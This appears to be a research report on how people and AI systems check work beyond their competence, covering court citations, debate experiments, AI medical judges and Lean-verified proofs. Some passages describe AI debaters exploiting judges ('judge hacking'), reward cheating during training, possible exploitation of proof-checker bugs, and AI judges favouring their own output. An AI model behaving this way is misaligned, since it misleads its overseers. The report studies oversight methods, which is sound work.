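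reliability of the average = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

By the same formula, three professors would reach 0.81. The problem has persisted since 1968. In *BenGER* (2026), several graders reviewed 45 solutions to German legal problems, a third of them written by AI, and a single grader's reliability was 0.63.

High reliability can come from a shared bias. In JudgmentBench, a lawyer picked the version meant to be better 67% of the time, and pooling about 17 choices for each comparison put the three quality levels in almost exactly the intended order. But the better versions were usually longer. Yang and colleagues ran another 300 comparisons in which they reversed which version was longer, and estimated that length accounted for about two-thirds of the lawyers' advantage over guessing. Longer legal work may be better, since it can cover more exceptions. But if lawyers simply prefer long answers,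 a larger panel won't correct that bias.

Evidence is mixed on whether checklists keep graders focused on substance. In a German mock exam that Nagl reviews, a detailed scoring scheme cut the spread between graders from 5.25 points to 2.94 on an 18-point scale. In JudgmentBench, lawyers who used a checklist gave the better version the higher score only 54% of the time, and took more than twice as long as those who chose between two versions. Both versions got the same score on about three-quarters of the individual criteria, so the checklists may have left out what made one better. Checklists might work better for finding a specific error, which the study didn't test.

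Lawyers can disagree without any of them being wrong. Nagl explains that under German law, examiners must not mark a solution wrong if it is defensible and well argued, even if they would have decided differently. In a Thai study that Nagl reviews, three examiners agreed much more where the grading rules were explicit (alpha of 0.75) than overall (0.36). Where the rules gave no guidance, 22 of 26 AI judges gave scores in or near the range of the majority's reading, and none reproduced the minority's, which was also defensible. A client deciding whether to sue would want to know that a reasonable minority of lawyers disagrees, which a majority verdict doesn't show.

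### Invented citations in court

Since 2023, court filings have been a kind of natural experiment in checking AI outputs. Nobody planted the errors for a study, and the people who submitted them had real cases to lose. In the best-known example, *Mata v. Avianca*, two New York lawyers filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. The airline's lawyers told the court that they couldn't find several of them. The judge couldn't either, so he asked the clerk of the appeals court that had supposedly decided one of the cases. The clerk confirmed that it didn't exist. As Hicks (2026) recounts in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, the judge then sanctioned the two lawyers.

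Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of decisions about such filings. It had 712 decisions in December 2025, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By October 10, 2026, it had 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to Vaquill, a legal technology company. Hicks says most of the cases involve people representing themselves.

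Judges and their staff sometimes find the errors themselves, and are especially well placed to do so when a brief misstates their own court's decisions. *Justices ask lawyer about 'significant errors' in AI filing* (Dickerson, 2026) describes West Virginia's highest court confronting a lawyer about misquotations and "fabricated" syllabus points, the numbered statements of law that the court attaches to its opinions. But the totals don't show how often a judge, a clerk or an opponent was the first to notice a fabrication. Finding out would require reading each decision, and some may not include this information.

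The totals also leave out fabrications that nobody caught. Charlotin warns, in a description quoted in beSpacific's *AI Hallucination Cases*, that the database does not cover the "necessarily wider" universe of fake citations. Social Science Space makes the same point about cases that courts failed to detect. A fabrication may also go unrecorded if the parties settle, or if the judge ignores it and decides the case on other grounds.

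We therefore can't tell how good courts are at catching fake citations. The 2,184 decisions could represent most of the affected filings or a small fraction of them. The rapid growth could come from more people using AI, more people looking for its mistakes, or both. The record also overrepresents the errors that are easiest to prove. A judge can establish in minutes that a case doesn't exist, but an AI's subtle misreading of a real case may look like ordinary bad lawyering.

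### Why an opponent is a different kind of checker

An opposing lawyer has more reason to look for mistakes than the doctors and volunteers in earlier sections, who had little to gain from finding any particular one. The lawyer can use a single mistake to discredit the other side's argument, and a client pays for the search. The lawyer also knows the facts of the dispute and which claims matter most to its outcome.

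This makes the judge's job much easier. Suppose a brief cites 30 cases and one is invented. A judge who checks three at random has a 10% chance of finding it. If the other side has already checked all 30 and points to the fake, the judge needs to look up only one. The opponent will raise some bad objections too, but the judge can reject them. The arrangement thus gives the search to someone motivated to find every error and the decision to someone with no stake in it. (Debate, a method for overseeing AI, has two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge for much the same reason.)

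However, an opponent looks only for errors that help their own side. If a chatbot overlooks the tenant's best argument, the landlord's lawyer has no reason to supply it. Professional rules require American lawyers to disclose a controlling decision that goes directly against their client if the other side has missed it, but lawyers don't otherwise have to improve the other side's case. A client whose lawyer relies on AI is therefore well protected from the other party's false claims but poorly protected from their own lawyer's omissions.

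Checking by opponents also requires two capable sides. A tenant without a lawyer may not know how to check the landlord's citations, or that they need checking. If both sides use the same AI, they may both accept the same misreading of a case. Most legal advice is never checked by an opponent. Nobody is paid to challenge a chatbot's answer about a will or an employment contract when the user first reads it, and by the time a dispute arises, it may be too late to fix a mistake.

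### Predicting the Supreme Court

Court rulings also provide definite outcomes for testing the predictions of crowds, experts and models. The classic study, *The Supreme Court Forecasting Project* (Ruger, Kim and colleagues, 2004), compared legal experts with a simple statistical model in predicting rulings from the US Supreme Court's 2002 term. The model used six facts about each case, such as which lower court it came from. It correctly predicted 75% of the outcomes, and the experts 59%.

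The main evidence on crowds comes from FantasySCOTUS, an online game in which anyone can predict Supreme Court justices' votes. *Crowdsourcing accurately and robustly predicts Supreme Court decisions* (Katz, Bommarito and Blackman, 2017) analyzed predictions by 7,284 players on 425 cases from 2011 to 2017. It tested 277,201 rules for combining the predictions, using only information available before each decision.

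| Method | Cases predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Always predict that the court will reverse the lower court | 64.6% |
| Majority vote of all players | 66.4% |
| Follow the most accurate player with at least five earlier cases | 72.8% |
| Average of all the rules tested | about 74% |
| Best rule tested | 80.8% |

A plain majority vote was barely more accurate than predicting a reversal every time, so the crowd's success came mostly from giving more weight to players with good records. The best rule used the 22 most accurate players with enough experience, and gave the top player about eight times as much weight as the last. But Katz and colleagues identified that rule only after seeing how all the rules had performed. Someone choosing a rule in 2011 could more reasonably have expected the rules' average accuracy, about 74%.

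The crowd's 80.8% and the experts' 59% do not show that crowds beat lawyers, because the two groups predicted different cases, about a decade apart, and the players in FantasySCOTUS could include lawyers. The model's 75% in 2002 is not directly comparable with the crowd's results either. Katz and colleagues put the accuracy of purely statistical models at about 70%, which suggests that a well-chosen crowd has a modest advantage. None of these studies tested today's AI models.

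Predicting a ruling is also different from checking a legal argument. Someone can predict well by knowing how each justice tends to vote, without reading the briefs. Yang and colleagues point out that a strong brief may lose because the facts are bad or the judge is unsympathetic, while a weak one may win because the law is clearly on its side. If a chatbot tells a tenant they should win and the tenant does, the chatbot's reasoning could still have been wrong.

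## Can AI help people check work above their competence?

AI can help non-experts judge answers they couldn't work out themselves, but the gains in experiments have been modest. People judged more accurately after reading a debate between two AI systems, but not after questioning a single system that might be arguing for the wrong answer. AI models can also act as judges. They can match doctors at checking whether a summary contains a particular fact, but are less reliable when the check requires clinical judgment.

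### The sandwiching test

Researchers can test whether an AI makes people better checkers only on questions that someone can grade. They call the usual test "sandwiching" because the AI's ability lies between that of the non-experts who use it and that of specialists. Non-experts try to answer the questions with the AI's help, and the researchers compare their answers with the specialists'. The non-experts can't consult the specialists, to imitate a future in which AI systems know more than any specialist.

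*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports an early experiment in which people could chat with an unreliable AI assistant while answering questions. Some questions came from MMLU, a test of knowledge across many subjects, and others were about long stories that people had too little time to read. People with the assistant did substantially better than the assistant alone, and better than they did without it.

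*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzes the conversations and suggests a less encouraging explanation for the MMLU result. People who ended up with the right answer sent fewer messages on average (4.5) than people who ended up with the wrong one (5.6), and those who sent none did best. Perhaps people gave their own answer when they knew it and accepted the AI's when they didn't. Harder questions could also have led to longer conversations, so the pattern doesn't prove this explanation. The pattern didn't appear for the questions about stories.

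Combining answers this way can beat both the person and the AI without any real checking. Suppose someone feels sure of half the answers and is right on 90% of those, but has to guess among four options on the rest:

| | AI right 70% of the time | AI right 98% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.5% | 57.5% |
| AI alone | 70% | 98% |
| Person's answer when sure, AI's otherwise | 80% | 94% |

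The person's knowledge fills gaps left by the weaker AI, but the person does more harm than good with the stronger one, like the doctors who overruled a model that was usually right. A method that will work on better models has to help people notice when the AI is wrong.

### Looking things up with an AI's help

Recchia and colleagues then tested whether an AI could help people research its answers. They hired 106 freelancers to judge answers to 48 two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. The freelancers saw an answer from GPT-4, which they knew was right most of the time, and spent about 20 minutes looking for evidence online. Half of them also got a list of questions that GPT-4 suggested they investigate.

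The freelancers with the list chose the right answer 73% of the time, and those without it 74%. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions, so after roughly 16 hours of research each, the freelancers did about as well as if they had accepted all of its answers.

They also became more confident in GPT-4's answers after doing the research, even when the answers were wrong. One participant who accepted a wrong answer had found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". Failing to find a contradiction is weak evidence when someone doesn't know where to look for one. The suggested questions didn't help much. For the 12 answers GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggestions would point a non-expert in the right direction.

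The research had some value, because people moved less toward GPT-4's answer when it was wrong than when it was right. But they had started by reading one side of the case. In a preliminary experiment with 192 people, Recchia and colleagues had some participants read AI-written arguments for both answers before chatting with an AI. These participants scored 73%, compared with 69% for people who only chatted and 75% for the AI alone. According to the longer version of *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), reading both arguments did improve accuracy on the questions the AI got wrong.

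Another option is to have an AI write a critique of the answer. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2022 study in which critiques helped people find about 50% more flaws in summaries, though those summaries were much simpler than most medical or legal work. The paper also points out that most oversight studies record only whether the judge reached the right verdict, not whether the judge found the real flaw. For example, someone might correctly reject the chatbot's two-hour rule for rilpivirine, but only because they wrongly believe that all HIV drugs are dangerous with antacids. The same belief would lead them to reject a correct answer that another HIV drug is safe with antacids.

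### How debate works

In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two copies of an AI argue for different answers and a less capable judge picks one. The hope is that refuting a lie is easier than telling one convincingly, which would give the debater with the right answer an advantage. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes how, in 2019, a team at OpenAI looked for ways to help non-experts get correct answers from experts.

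The largest recent experiment with human judges is by Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Its debates worked like this:

1. The researchers wrote two statements on a subject, one true and one false.
2. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 had to defend the true statement, and another copy the false one.
3. In each of three rounds, both debaters wrote up to 100 words at the same time, having seen only the earlier rounds.
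4. The judge read all three rounds and chose a statement.

In one debate, the first debater defended the true statement that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The second defended the false statement that the government had paid for research into such flights and decided they weren't viable. The first mentioned Concorde, a supersonic airliner that carried passengers from 1976, and the second had to argue that "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist". Judges who have heard of Concorde can settle this easily, but others must decide which debater is making things up.

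The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which one copy of the AI argues for one statement while the judge asks it questions. The consultant has to defend the false statement half the time, so a judge who believes everything it writes is right half the time.

Ordinary consultancy is a tougher situation than most people face, because a chatbot normally gives the answer it considers most likely. In open consultancy, the AI chooses which answer to defend, as GPT-4 did in the experiment with freelancers. Recchia and colleagues knew of no public test with human judges in which any oversight method had beaten open consultancy with a leading model. Beating ordinary consultancy shows that debate helps against an AI that may be arguing for something false, but not that debate is better than asking a good chatbot.

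Earlier results depended heavily on what the judge could see. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), the debaters could read a science-fiction story that the judge couldn't, and human judges outperformed AI judges in every version tested. In several such studies reviewed by Carro and colleagues, debate generally beat consultancy when the debaters had a text the judge couldn't see. Without one, debate didn't consistently beat having the judge answer directly, and in one study it helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

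### What human judges gained

Carro and colleagues recruited about 690 people online for their human experiments and analyzed the answers of 507, after excluding others for reasons such as failing an attention check. The topics were ten scientific and technological developments, such as mirror-image molecules and controlled nuclear fusion. Participants chose a statement before and after the debate or consultancy and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The counts here follow from the published percentages:

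| | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 80 | 92 |
| Right before | 51.3% | 41.3% |
| Right after | 48.8% | 57.6% |
| Began wrong, ended right | 16 of 39 | 19 of 54 |
| Began right, ended wrong | 18 of 41 | 4 of 38 |
| Average confidence before | 57 | 58 |
| Average confidence after | 73 | 68 |

The consultant was persuasive whether it argued for the right answer or the wrong one. It changed the minds of about four in ten people, whether they began right or wrong, and left both groups more confident. Debate corrected a similar share of the people who began wrong, but only about one in ten of those who began right gave up their answer. Debate helped mainly because the debater defending the right answer could stop people from being talked out of it.

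The improvement from 41.3% to 57.6% was statistically significant, but it came from only 23 people who changed their answers. The judges also began below the 50% expected from guessing. With 92 people, a final score of 57.6% could easily be due to chance. The gap between the final scores for debate and consultancy could also easily be due to chance.

In three of the study's experiments, including this one, people read a debate and answered the same question before and after. Across about 320 participants, accuracy rose from about 48% to 59%. This is a smaller gain but a better estimate, and the final accuracy is clearly above chance.

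Judges' confidence after a debate also helped predict whether their answers were right. In one pool of judges, about 61% of all answers were right, compared with 75% of those given with a confidence rating of 85 or higher. These confident answers made up 28% of the total. An organization could accept them and send the rest to a specialist, though one in four of the accepted answers would still be wrong.

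### What the judges already believed

Carro and colleagues also asked each participant a general question about the topic, such as whether anyone had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. After the debate, accuracy on the specific question rose from 62% to 70% among people with the correct general belief, and from 20% to 44% among people with the wrong one. Debate seems to have helped the second group more, but most of them were still wrong afterwards, so a jury of people with the same misconception would probably still have chosen the wrong answer.

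The researchers gave 89 other people a question the debate hadn't covered, to see whether people had changed their minds about the topic or only about one claim. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the increase could be due to chance.

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found that AI judges' prior beliefs also played a significant role in their verdicts on subjective questions. Debaters were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. If two copies of a model both believe that two hours is long enough between rilpivirine and any antacid, the copy assigned to defend a four-hour gap may argue poorly, and the judge may never learn what the drug's label says.

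The debates in Carro and colleagues' study were also easier to judge than much specialized work. The questions required unfamiliar facts but no long chain of reasoning, and anyone allowed to search the web could have settled many of them in a minute. The researchers wrote the statements themselves, and no specialist checked them. They counted it as true that 3D printing has enabled people to make human organs, but that depends on what counts as an organ. A judge of an argument about cancer treatment would face harder questions and might have no clear fact like the one about Concorde to rely on.

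### Does it help to have several judges?

The most accurate results came from groups of three. Carro and colleagues formed 72 of these groups after the experiments by combining the answers of people who had read the same debate. A majority vote was right in 43.1% of the groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. When more confident people's votes counted for more, the figures were 45.8% before and 65.3% after.

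Most of the improvement came from the debate rather than the vote. If three independent people are each right 59% of the time, their majority is right about 63% of the time, so voting should add about four points. Weighting the votes by confidence made little difference, giving the right answer in 47 groups compared with 45 for a plain majority vote.

In another experiment, discussion didn't improve accuracy. People read a debate alone and then talked about it online in small groups for 3 to 10 minutes. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it, although they ended up more confident than they were before the debate. For someone organizing a panel, collecting separate votes is cheaper and at least as accurate.

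### When AI models judge the debate

If AI models could judge debates, people wouldn't have to read them. Carro and colleagues tested this with several models that were less capable than the debaters:

| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
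| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemma, a small open model, are clearly larger than chance would produce. The stronger judges already got most of the answers right, so they had little room to improve. Gemma ended up doing no better than random guessing, perhaps because it couldn't distinguish good arguments from bad ones.

The researchers told some of the judge models to believe a true or false general statement about the topic, so that they would have something to learn. Debate then helped GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but not Claude Sonnet 4. These results are hard to interpret because the researchers also told the judges to change their minds if the arguments were strong enough. A judge that kept its false belief may only have been following its interpretation of the instructions.

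Panels of these judges had a worse problem, which is that members with the right answer often gave in to a mistaken majority. The table shows how often judges in the minority changed their answers during discussion:

| Panel | Right minority switched to the wrong answer | Wrong minority switched to the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Three judges from a mix of models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
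| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Seven judges from a mix of models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In the uniform panels, judges with the right answer gave it up more often than judges with the wrong answer corrected it, even though the minority with the right answer was more confident than the majority. The reverse was true in the mixed panels, where discussion raised the accuracy of panels of seven from 58.3% to 64.3%. For panels of three, the difference between uniform and mixed panels could be due to chance.

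Requiring the panel to agree on one answer was especially harmful. In uniform panels of three, 54% of minority judges switched their answer when agreement was required, compared with 25% when they were free to disagree. Panels of seven were no more accurate than panels of three.

These findings are about AI judges whose beliefs were given to them by researchers, so they don't show that human minorities give way in the same manner. Each judge on the mixed panels also had its own fictional personality and may have run on a different model, and either difference could have caused the improvement.

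### Could a jury resist a persuasive debater?

A debater can win without being right if it can find out what misleads its judge. Researchers call this judge hacking. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 paper in which Voudouris, Witte and Akata show that a judge's predictable errors could let a dishonest debater win and suggest that diverse juries could reduce the risk.

A jury of diverse judges protects against tricks that fool a minority of people, but not against misconceptions that most people share. If a misleading argument works on 30% of judges, a debater who uses it has a 30% chance of winning against one judge. The chance is the same against five copies of that judge, since either all five will fall for it or none will. Against five judges whose weaknesses are independent, the debater has to persuade at least three, and the chance falls to 16%. But if the argument works on 60% of judges,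 using five independent judges instead of one raises the debater's chance from 60% to 68%.

A capable debater could also try many arguments and keep whichever one persuades the most jurors. A jury's average performance against ordinary debaters is weak evidence of how well it would resist this tactic. In the study by Carro and colleagues, the debaters defended statements the researchers had assigned and weren't trained against the juries, so the researchers didn't test whether a diverse jury can resist a debater that has learned the jury's weaknesses. They also didn't test voting with diverse AI panels.

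Carro and colleagues review experiments that trained models through debate, with mixed results. In one, training a model through debates in front of a weaker AI judge made its answers to mathematics problems more accurate, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. In another, models trained through debate were less prone to seek rewards by cheating than models trained with a standard method in which an AI gives the feedback.

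A bad argument could survive even against an honest, careful opponent if it is long and contains a flaw that neither side can locate. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose a form of debate meant to deal with such arguments. *FindTheFlaws* describes a different problem. If a model recognizes the right answer from many small clues that it can't put into words, debate could teach it to choose an answer that is easier to defend. In medicine, this could happen with a scan that looks wrong to an experienced eye for no single reason.

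### AI juries that grade medical text

Most AI judges grade another model's output, usually against a list of criteria, rather than judging a debate. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2025) used a jury of ten models to check AI-written discharge summaries, which describe a patient's stay in hospital. Senior doctors had chosen three important facts for each of 30 patients, such as an appointment the following week to remove a small skin cancer. The models voted on whether each summary included each fact.

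Seven physicians did the same task separately, and their majority verdict was the reference standard. For one set of summaries, the jury's kappa with that majority was 0.81, while a single physician's kappa with the majority of the other six averaged 0.67. This comparison is fairer than many because no physician's own vote counted toward the verdict used to assess them.

The difference might still be chance, since its plausible range runs from −0.01 (the jury slightly worse) to 0.29 (the jury much better). For summaries from a second AI system, the jury's kappa was 0.75, almost the same as a single physician's. In this study, then, the jury was about as good as one physician or better. It also agreed with the physicians more than its individual members did, so pooling the models' votes helped.

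However, the doctors had already done the most difficult part by listing the essential facts. Doctors, lawyers and Wikipedia editors all tend to miss omissions, but a list gives them specific facts to look for. The models only had to check whether the summary mentioned the skin cancer appointment, not decide whether it mattered.

AI judges look less dependable when the question requires judgment. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) removed the second half of the user's last message from HealthBench conversations and asked four models to reply. A safe reply would acknowledge that something was missing or ask about it. Four AI judges and two independent clinicians assessed 50 of the replies.

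The four AI judges approved between 66% and 84% of the replies. All four were significantly more lenient than the stricter clinician, who approved 52%, but the other clinician approved 70%, which is within the AI judges' range. The study supports a warning that AI judges may be too lenient with overconfident replies, but it can't establish how strict they should be.

Some of the test items were also poor. The cut fell in the middle of a word in 24 of the 33 different messages, and 14 messages could still be answered. Afrasyab, who was also a third human rater, picked out 28 replies to medical questions that really lacked important information. The AI judges approved 79% of these replies on average, and the two clinicians approved 46% and 68%, so the gap doesn't seem to come only from the poor items.

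### When agreement depends on the experts

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies that used AI judges in healthcare. Across the 13 studies compared on raw agreement, the AI judges agreed with experts 66% to 96% of the time, with a median of 83%. Agreement tended to be higher on well-defined tasks than on subjective ones such as counseling.

These figures depend heavily on how researchers define agreement. In one study in the review, the same answers from an AI judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time, but with the majority of the experts only 51% of the time.

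The first standard can be generous. Suppose three experts answer yes-or-no questions, agreeing on 60% of them and splitting two to one on the rest. A judge that flips a coin will match the experts on half of the unanimous questions. On the split questions, it will match at least one expert whatever it answers, so its score is 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 100% = 70%. Scored against the majority answer, it gets 50%.

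A minority of experts can be right or can hold another reasonable view, so the majority isn't always the better standard. But a hospital that reads "83% agreement with experts" should check whether a coin toss would have scored 70%.

### Why models favor their own work and share mistakes

AI judges tend to favor their own answers. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that the research group Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, and the models preferred their own output to better human work. If a model both writes a report and decides whether it is good enough, people relying on the report may never see a better one.

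Afrasyab found a similar preference for models from the judge's own company. After adjusting for how lenient each judge was overall, Afrasyab compared the actual pairing of judges and companies with every other way of matching the four judges to the four models. The actual pairing showed the strongest preference of all 24. A judge from the same company raised GPT-5.5's chance of approval by about 10 percentage points, enough to change which model appeared least overconfident.

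One reason may be that a model grades its answer by the same standard it used to write it. A model that left out a warning probably gave the warning little weight, so it may not detect the omission when it grades the answer. Afrasyab also cites evidence that models can recognize their own writing and favor it.

Choosing an AI judge from a different company should keep it from favoring its own company's models, but the judge and the model it checks can still share mistakes. Companies train their models on much of the same text, so a common error in that text can end up in all of them. Li and colleagues explain that models from the same family are especially likely to share gaps in their knowledge. A judge can't mark down an error that it would have made itself. It may instead reward the answer for being fluent, well organized or confident, a tendency that Li and colleagues also found in AI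 judges.

Planting known errors is a better way to find shared mistakes than comparing models with each other. In one study that Li and colleagues review, Claude Opus 4.6's agreement with human annotators fell from a kappa of 0.78 on ordinary medical concepts to 0.24 on concepts the researchers had altered.

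## What can be done when no single expert can judge the work?

People can split the work into parts and give each part to a person or program able to check it. In November 2026, mathematicians used this method to confirm a proof within a day, though none of them had read it in full. The method is harder to use for judging whether an encryption standard is safe or a treatment suits a patient, because a computer can test only some of the parts.

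### Seventeen million lines

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, says that the zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers all lie on one line, apart from some "trivial" ones. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains that Alpöge released a four-page note instead of a paper, along with source code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The code was about 17 million lines long, so someone reading a line a second for eight hours a day would need more than a year and a half to finish it.

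*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been exhaustively checked against the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, a small program called the kernel does this check. It needs no built-in knowledge of number theory, and it rejects a proof if any step doesn't follow.

But the kernel doesn't check whether the theorem is the one people care about. The lecture notes *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* give the example of a theorem that a number is odd if it is prime and equal to 4. Lean accepts the proof because no prime equals 4, so the theorem doesn't apply to any number.

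Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, lists four questions to ask before trusting a proof like Alpöge's. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answers all four:

| Question | How the community answered it |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement say what mathematicians mean? | Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it |
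| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same output file |
| Does the code prove that exact statement? | Two independent programs compared them |
| Is the proof valid? | Lean's kernel and several other checkers accepted it |

The question about the statement was unusually easy to answer here because nobody could have adjusted the formal version to suit the proof. Mathlib, Lean's main shared library of mathematics, already included the Riemann hypothesis, and *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described the formal version sixteen months before the proof came out.

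Other theorems are much harder to match to their formal statements. The company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about symmetry. To be sure the formal statement is right, someone would have to read roughly 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the most exotic groups. The best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it, since a mistake in the definitions could easily have made it false.

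### Hidden assumptions and faulty checkers

Lean lets people declare axioms, which are statements it accepts without proof, so someone could declare the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom and then "prove" it in one line. The program Comparator guards against this by testing a proof against a fixed statement and a list of permitted axioms, according to its documentation on Reservoir, a site for Lean software. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* describes a separate check at the University of Waterloo. The check scanned all 175,187 files for anything that could introduce an unproved assumption, and found that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

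The kernel could also have bugs. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, and that several were found in Lean's kernel and other proof checkers. Some people worried that an AI might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof, although Breitner has not seen an AI try this without being asked to.

The usual protection is to run the proof through several checkers written by different people, since they are unlikely to share a bug. They could still share a flaw in Lean's underlying logic, so the community also used two checkers formally proven to be unable to accept a false proof. That guarantee relies on set theory, as most of mathematics does. The checkers worked on an exported copy of Alpöge's proof that couldn't run any code, in case the original contained something malicious.

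By November 21, the Lean and Mathlib communities had declared full confidence in the proof. Rubinstein finished checking it the same day. In one check, an independent kernel accepted all 1,484,729 declarations that the theorems depend on. Rubinstein ran the checks with Claude Code, an AI tool from the company that produced the proof. This is less worrying than having a model judge its own work, because the kernels determined the results and anyone can rerun the published scripts. On November 25, a team at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which six kernels also accepted.

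The people checking the proof were a crowd of sorts, but they didn't vote. If one of them had found an extra axiom and others had confirmed it, the number of people who had already approved the proof wouldn't have mattered.

### When the proof and the paper differ

Many AI-generated results come as a written paper with Lean code attached, and readers may easily assume that the code verifies the paper. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers. Xena reports that 290 of the theorems came with Lean code, but that for about 38 of them (13%) the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an open problem since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI hadn't said that the code covered every main result.

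A formal proof and a written proof may reach the same theorem by different arguments. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) examine OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. They argue that the formal Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one. The formal theorem still stands, but mathematicians who want to build on the written argument have to check it themselves.

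Alpöge's proof avoided this problem because it had no paper, so only the statement had to match. The drawback is that people are still working out why the proof works. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide with help from several AI models, but its version of the argument rests on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove outright.

In Number 10's *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), the computer scientist Richard DeMillo objects that people treat machine-checked proofs as beyond question and skip the debate that makes mathematics reliable. His objection is a weak reason to doubt the Riemann proof, because experts had already scrutinized its statement, the part a computer couldn't check. It is a better reason not to trust a whole paper just because part of it has a formal proof.

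### What would an attack on encryption cost?

Also in November 2026, a panel of cryptographers had to judge what other AI-generated proofs meant for real systems. The proofs concerned lattice cryptography, which protects data with mathematical problems that are supposed to be hard even for quantum computers. Two US standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use lattices with extra structure that makes them more efficient. Most web browsers support ML-KEM, and the messaging services Signal and iMessage use it.

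On November 16, Anthropic shared its results with several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group, or CIRG, which has 21 members from universities and companies. The group published its view two weeks later in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The most prominent result was a quantum algorithm for attacking some structured lattices. Leaving out some smaller factors, its running time is:

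n^(poly(k) × log n)

Here n is the size of each structured component, k is the number of components, and poly(k) is some polynomial in k. If k stays fixed, the time grows much more slowly with n than an exponential such as 2ⁿ, which is why the result surprised cryptographers.

Computer-checked proofs can establish a formula like this, but the formula doesn't show whether people's messages are safe. CIRG estimated that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations against the smallest versions of the standards. That is vastly more than the best known attacks need, and even those are far out of reach. But someone who ignored k and all the constants might take n = 256 from the ML-KEM standard, calculate 256⁸, or 2⁶⁴ operations, and conclude that the standard was in serious trouble.

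In the formula, the attack's advantage appears as n increases, but the ML-KEM and ML-DSA standards keep n at 256 and increase k to get more security. Tsai (2026), in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's view that the practical effect might depend strongly on whether anyone can improve the attack for larger k.

| Question | What can answer it |
|---|---|
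| Does the formal theorem follow from the axioms? | Lean |
| Does it say the same as the paper? | People comparing the two |
| What would the attack cost against ML-KEM? | Calculations by cryptographers, which here used AI models |
| Will somebody find a much cheaper version? | Expert forecasts |
| Should organizations keep adopting the standards? | A judgment about competing risks |

CIRG expected the attack to improve soon but didn't know whether the improvements would make the real standards easier to break. It still recommended moving to the new standards, because a quantum computer could break the older systems with far fewer resources. It also encouraged combining schemes based on different kinds of mathematics. This is similar to using several proof checkers, since one discovery is less likely to defeat both schemes.

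The panel had to take some of Anthropic's report on trust. Anthropic said it had found no better attacks using ordinary computers, and no better quantum attacks on lattices without the extra structure. An algorithm can demonstrate that an attack exists, but a failed search gives reviewers nothing comparable to check. The systems may be strong, or nobody may have looked in the right place. CIRG therefore asked AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems they couldn't break and how much effort they put into each.

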